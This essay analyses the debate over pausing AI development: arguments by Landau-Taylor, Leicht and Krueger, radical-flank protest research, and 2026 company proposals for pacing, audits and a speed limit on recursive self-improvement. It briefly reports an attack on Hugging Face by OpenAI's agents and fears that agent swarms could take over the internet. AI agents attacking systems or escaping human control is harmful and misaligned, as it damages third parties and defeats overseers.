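Campaigners can also do harm when people believe them. Landau-Taylor argues that every warning about AI's power is also an advertisement for it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, to which Thiel had donated. Yudkowsky's essays did much to start the movement against dangerous AI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an earlier open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and helped to found OpenAI months later. From 2015, the leaders of the effective altruism movement invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

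Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond as the founders did. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide the future, the government will develop AI for the military, probably with the same researchers.

The worst result for campaigners would be if people believed the warning but refused to pause. Investors and generals would learn how powerful AI might become, and nobody would slow down. Landau-Taylor's argument is therefore relevant to failed calls for a pause, even though most of his examples are of successful persuasion.

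Warnings about AI probably did more to promote its development in 2013 than they do now. DeepMind and OpenAI might well have started later without the AI safety movement's money and ideas, although Google and Facebook were already building AI laboratories. Since ChatGPT, the companies' revenue has drawn far more attention to AI than any warning could. Musk's decision to start a company after signing the 2023 letter looks like an example of a warning promoting AI, but he had co-founded OpenAI eight years earlier and already thought AI mattered.

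The claim about governments is also too strong. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that fear of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, despite their hostility. Both countries had also built enormous arsenals, so a frightened government may race and regulate at the same time, much as the US government is doing in December 2026.

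### Leicht's case against asking for a pause

Leicht bases his argument on a fairly hopeful view of how AI is developing. He sees three advantages in the present situation:

- There is little spare computing power for a new technique to exploit suddenly, so progress is gradual and depends on large facilities that governments can track.
- Several private companies lead the field, which means that no single company or government controls it.
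- Democracies control most of the supply chain, including the chips.

A pause would put all three at risk, because whatever industry emerged afterwards might lack them.

Leicht also questions whether a pause could win enough votes. The demand appeals to the populist left and right. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, for example, sympathised with the concerns behind Sanders's data center moratorium. But Leicht points out that earlier ideas with this kind of support, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success in Congress. Moderates distrust proposals that come from both fringes at once, and a bill needs many of their votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

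Even if the coalition did grow large enough, Leicht thinks it would pass the wrong bill. People worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, and would win most disputes over the details. Their politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries. An international treaty would take much longer and could fail if even one country refused to join, so these politicians would probably settle for the purely American pause he fears.

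Supporters of a pause often reply that an extreme demand makes moderate ones easier to accept. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. Leicht argues that a positive effect needs moderates who share the movement's broad aims, and that the call for a pause has no such moderates. Within hours of the moratorium's introduction, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it, using labels such as "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin's more moderate AI proposal seemed to be about a different subject.

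Leicht adds that a diluted demand would do less good in AI policy than in climate policy. Any cut in emissions advances a climate campaigner's goal, but a moderate who borrows from the movement against AI will probably adopt its popular complaints about jobs and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

His own plan is to begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then develop independent testing, and finally write narrow rules for the problems found in testing. He fears that a fight over a pause will drag this work into presidential politics.

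The moderates did condemn the moratorium, as Leicht expected, but this has not yet stopped his programme. Two of the three federal bills of December 2026 rely on the independent testing he wants, and sponsors such as Adam Schiff and Celeste Maloy belong to neither populist wing. Leicht could not find moderates like these in March, though the summer's incidents probably did more to produce them than the demand for a pause did.

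### Krueger's reply

Krueger wrote *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* soon after Leicht's essay appeared. He argues that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, whereas Leicht treats it as a new random draw from possible futures. Leicht conceded in the comments that his essay had not developed this point well, but defended it. He doubts that the companies and their investors would survive the shock of a pause in their present form. He adds that others would still want very capable AI and might look for methods that need fewer large facilities and are therefore harder to regulate.

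Krueger's main objection is that Leicht assumes politics will stay much as it is. He cites research by Blue Rose, a polling firm, which found that AI was gaining importance with voters faster than any other issue. He also thinks a campaign for an international pause can be useful even if it fails, because it makes people more aware of the danger and builds support for any policy that addresses it, not just for a weaker pause.

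In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, Krueger expects very little middle ground between a society too unconcerned to do anything substantial about AI and one so alarmed that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. He argues that ordinary people can understand "stop", while a complicated system of oversight requires them to trust experts and governments. One commenter objected that strong public disapproval often fails to stop governments and companies when the profits or military advantages are large enough. Another replied that public concern works less directly, by showing already worried politicians that voters will support them if they act.

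They also disagree about whether the national security establishment would prevent a bad, purely American pause. Krueger expects it to resist a pause bill, and he expects the president to either veto the bill or negotiate an international agreement instead. Leicht answered that this requires an oddly exact balance of power. The movement would have to be strong enough to force a pause through Congress, and security officials strong enough to delay it for months or years but not to stop it.

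Krueger makes a similar complaint about Leicht's theory, in which people worried about catastrophe have just enough influence to popularise a pause but not enough to shape it. The one piece of evidence on this comes from Yudkowsky, who recounts that people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that AI built in another country would be just as dangerous, and they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. So a campaigner concerned about extinction seems to have changed the details, though the sponsors were sympathetic and never had to bargain for sixty Senate votes. Leicht considers export controls inadequate anyway, because supply chains can move.

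These arguments rest on different views of why a pause would become popular. Krueger thinks this will happen mainly if people come to believe that AI could replace humanity, in which case they will insist on a pause that prevents it. Leicht thinks support will come from worries about jobs and electricity bills and from dislike of technology companies, in which case the people worried about extinction will have endorsed a policy that doesn't help them.

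The evidence from November and December 2026 is mixed. Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could, probably for local reasons, which fits Leicht's account. But Congress responded with bills about testing and releasing dangerous models, which better fits Krueger's.

In his defence, Krueger argues that "stop AI" is such an obvious idea that it would have spread without people like him. If he's right, campaigners like him can't claim much credit for the public's concern.

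### What experiments show about radical flanks

Leicht's claim about moderates can be compared with research on other movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, the first on animal rights and the second on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

Participants first read about one activist group, whose description varied. In the animal rights experiment, its demands were either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The average scores for the moderate group were:

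| First group's demands | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Overall, support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3. Both gaps equal about 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. With an effect this small, a random person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who had not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Contrast seems to explain the effect, because people saw the moderate group's own tactics as milder after reading about the radical ones.

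Radical tactics hurt the group that used them much more than they helped the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they reduced support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99. Radical demands caused a larger drop, from 4.46 to 2.53, and had no clear effect on support for the moderate group.

The result for demands is the most relevant to AI, because the 2023 letter and the moratorium bill made radical demands entirely peacefully. The closest comparison is between the two scores under peaceful tactics, 4.90 and 5.12. The difference is consistent with radical demands helping moderates, but it is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

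Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. With more time in between, people might remember only that the movement had extremists, and opponents can encourage that impression.

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund finances disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in this result.

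A comparison over two weeks cannot rule out other causes, and the annual UN climate conference took place in the same month. Ostarek and colleagues linked the increase in support to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, which makes the protests a more likely explanation. But people who follow climate news closely probably heard more about both the protests and the conference.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not help a more moderate group. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments with 485 and 455 participants. In one, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the other, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with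 the cause reacted more strongly in the second experiment.

A small positive effect on moderate groups is therefore plausible but not dependable, and it is smaller than a legislator would need to see before changing a vote.

### Are the conditions right in AI?

Contrast with radicals can help a moderate group only if people know of the group and regard it as different from the radicals. AI has had moderate groups for some time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, campaigns for safety standards and has always been less radical than Pause AI, which calls for a pause. But Landau-Taylor lists both as members of one "AI Doomer" coalition. Simpson and colleagues warn that this kind of association could cancel a positive effect.

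A politician who condemns a moratorium and then proposes strict testing may also help the testing bill by distancing it from the more radical demand. Leicht sees condemnation of the pause as a loss for its supporters, but it is one only if the politician then proposes nothing about the danger, or something weaker than before. Slotkin's proposal in March may have been such a loss, but Schiff's licensing bill in December was not.

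Most of the research also measures public opinion of activist groups, whereas Leicht's prediction is about senators. Senators voting on an AI bill have donors and a party to consider, and nobody has run an experiment like the animal rights one with them.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and violence

Some opponents of AI have used more disruptive methods than letters. Members of the protest group Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The hunger strikes received press coverage, but neither company stopped its work.

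These methods differ in how they affect other people. A hunger strike harms mainly the striker and disrupts almost nobody else, so research on blocked motorways has little bearing on it. A blockade of an AI company is more like a blocked motorway, though it inconveniences employees rather than thousands of drivers.

Research on climate protest suggests that blockades damage the protesters' image more reliably than their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, that found no evidence that disruptive tactics reduced support for climate action in general. In a survey experiment, Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. However, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments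 on several movements in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) studied a whole campaign in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. Just Stop Oil received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth between 2022 and 2025, but much of it was about crime and disruption. The *Daily Mail* called the activists "eco-zealots" in 32% of the articles that mentioned them. The campaign did not turn the public against Britain's climate targets, and it forced politicians to discuss its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences.

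The campaign's effect on the climate movement itself is less clear. Courts sent five Just Stop Oil activists to prison for between four and five years in July 2024, and Berglund and colleagues call the effect on state repression ambiguous. AI protesters could face the same problem, and stricter protest laws would also apply to campaigners who had never blocked an entrance.

Violence is a separate matter because it threatens people and gives the state an obvious reason to intervene. A single threat can also force peaceful campaigners to spend time explaining that they oppose violence. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence.

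Yudkowsky, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence could not prevent that. If someone removed one researcher or ruined one company, others would buy the chips and carry on. Violent factions also lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose support any worldwide ban would need. He wants governments to enforce such a ban, by force if diplomacy fails.

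That last point has caused him trouble since 2023, when he wrote in TIME magazine that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was writing about governments enforcing a treaty, but the wording was vivid enough for some of his opponents to present it as a call for terrorism and falsely quote him as calling for people to bomb data centers.

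## The slowdown proposed by AI company heads in 2026

The campaigners of 2023 wanted AI companies to stop. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies asked the US government to help slow them down, and the government refused. Less than three weeks later, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that contained a weak version of part of the request. By early December the companies had agreed on dates for carrying it out. The proposal looked like a failure in mid-September, but by December it was less clear whether it had failed.

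### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

Anthropic had raised the idea in June. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each model helps make a better one, which then helps more with the next, so progress could speed up until people can no longer follow it.

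On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, so that the option would exist if AI began to advance faster than its developers could keep up with. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

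Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

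He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Some banking supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
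3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

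Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a slowdown. They and Amodei led four of the companies that earlier campaigners had most wanted to restrain.

### Refusal and a lawsuit

The second step depended on the government. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Several companies could slow down together, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety.

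David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, rejected the waiver. Trump rejected the slowdown itself, citing competition with China. Congress did not step in. At the end of the month, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made the House's earlier plans for AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

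On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. But the subscribers treated public statements as evidence of collusion, which gave company lawyers a reason to discourage further statements.

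With both the waiver and the slowdown refused, Amodei's proposal had failed within a week.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the accord's main terms. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent auditor who would assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

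Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, but the two are only partly alike. Under the accord, an auditor may see only what the company chooses to show, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to have continuous access, much like employees. The accord also set no limits on the rate of progress, and on the day he signed it Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

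Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The task force that oversees the accord is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the choice of its leader on 4 October.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee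 to review compliance. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What is binding

None of these commitments is binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding" even after the companies had agreed to the deadlines. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

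An internal team also has only as much power as its managers allow. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

The binding rules on AI companies are separate from this proposal. California and New York require safety plans and incident reports, and companies can be liable for harm under older laws. For example, a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and fraud. These laws may make a company more careful, but none limits how fast it can improve its models.

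Measured against Amodei's three steps, the proposal looks different at each date:

| Step | 18 September | 30 September | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic's promise only | Six companies promise auditors | Deadline for hiring auditors; evaluators at work in Anthropic |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Washington opposed | Absent from the accord | Absent from the accord; Anthropic tries a short wait |
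| Coordination with China | No agreement | Channel for AI incidents | Channel for AI incidents, but no limit on pace |

Most of the changes are in the first row. The companies and the government have agreed to more checking, but not to the slowdown the proposal is named for.

### The speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a possible federal law. He wanted it to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Unlike the accord, the law would be compulsory, and the government could block a model's release and its use inside the company.

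The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wanted to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he did not want to forbid routine uses such as writing code that filters data, which AI companies have relied on for years. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

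A company could still sell the new model during that time and continue its research with older ones. The wait slows the cycle of improvement because it delays when each generation of models starts helping with the next.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

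### Has any company slowed down?

Anthropic has slowed parts of its work. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 people are moving to safety work, and quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Anthropic has also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

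OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Halting a rollout costs revenue for a company that sells access to its models, but it does not necessarily slow the research behind them.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if developers kept to it throughout the period of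 rapid self-improvement.

By the same modelling, the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and its findings can be used in the later training run. All these numbers are the middle of wide ranges and depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed. Still, the pretraining delay probably does less than the other measure, even though it sounds larger.

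The companies may also be speeding up by more than they are slowing down. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double the old pace, a company could stop completely for six weeks and, after six more weeks of work, be as far along as if it had continued at the old pace throughout.

Some people who want a slowdown therefore regard Amodei's offer as trivial. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland is more welcoming and sees some value in practising the technique. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown,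 and he wants an immediate pause in AI research to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.

### Why the White House moved

The hacking incidents are an obvious explanation for the change in Washington, and Duball lists them first, alongside the developers' own calls for pacing. The attack on Hugging Face may have made some response likely without determining its timing or form. It took place in July, and Trump was still rejecting a slowdown in September.

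Amodei's proposal fits the timing better, since the accord followed it by 17 days. It may also have made agreement easier. Trump disliked regulation but could accept promises that the companies volunteered, and he praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord's content is weaker evidence of Amodei's influence. Auditors, internal controls and board committees are ordinary tools of corporate oversight, and Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord left out Amodei's more distinctive ideas, such as evaluators with employee-like access and limits on the rate of progress.

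The midterm elections were five weeks away when Trump signed. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and the executives also agreed to reduce opposition to data centers by giving money to local schools or lowering energy costs. This part of the package was unrelated to audits, so it looks like a response to voters. The Republicans' defeat in November came too late to explain the accord, but it might help explain the December deadlines. By then Congress was discussing several strict bills, and voluntary progress gave the bills' opponents an argument for waiting. No public evidence shows that this was the motive for the deadlines.

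Talks with China probably did the least to bring about the audits. During President Xi Jinping's visit in the week before the accord, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. This was some progress towards Amodei's third step, and it slightly weakened the argument that China would not match any American restraint. But Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading", so he is unlikely to have accepted auditors because of the talks.

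The incidents seem to have created the pressure, while the election made a visible response more attractive. The proposal may have helped mainly by showing which response the companies would accept. If so, the accord might have looked much the same without Amodei's essay, though perhaps it would have come later. Anthropic's delays are easier to attribute to the proposal, because Amodei presented them as first steps towards the law he wanted.

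### Does a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Many people doubt the motives of an AI company that asks for a slowdown. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls Anthropic's June proposal "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because that revenue would continue while competitors paused. Limits on new models could also preserve the companies' current ranking, and newcomers may be less able than large companies to afford to comply with the rules.

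Amodei's essays give the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the second essay, he argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively if it leads, but admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic can set an example from second place, and that its strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. On either account, Anthropic has a reason to favour a slowdown that leaves it in the lead.

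Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so its rivals can use their newest models for research immediately. The delay to pretraining also applies only to Anthropic. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would not have accepted these delays until everyone else had to stop too. But the delays are small sacrifices, and they would set Anthropic back much less than a long wait that rivals ignored.

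Amodei has also taken positions that would expose Anthropic to more pressure. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, so complying with safety rules would not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. These positions are in some tension with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which Hashim considered weak. Anthropic's lobbying in Congress will be better evidence of its aims than either essay.

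Self-interest doesn't make the argument for a slowdown wrong, either. A slowdown could reduce the risk of losing control of AI and also suit the companies that are ahead. Both effects depend on its design. A waiting period for the most capable new models would restrain the leaders first and might let others catch up, while a fixed limit on everyone's research would tend to keep the leaders ahead. Expensive audits would favour large companies unless smaller ones were exempt, as they are from most of the duties in California's SB 53.

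If the critics are right about who benefits, a failed proposal could help the leading companies more than a successful one, because they would look cautious without having to slow down. Under the accord, six companies will have written their own minimum standards by the end of January, and the signatories have already suggested that its steps could become law. If Congress copies those standards, later competitors will have to meet requirements that today's leaders designed for themselves.

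So far there is little sign of that advantage. The federal bills of December would have the government and independent testers, not the six companies, set or enforce the rules. The warnings from the companies' leaders have also made it harder for the industry to argue that strict rules are unnecessary, and the subscribers' lawsuit made supporting a slowdown legally risky.

Anthropic's share price is inconclusive evidence. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 in the week before the second essay, but on the morning of 30 November they rose about 8% to $98.85. Investors may have thought that pacing would help the company or that a 14-day wait was too short to hurt it, or they may have been reacting to something else.
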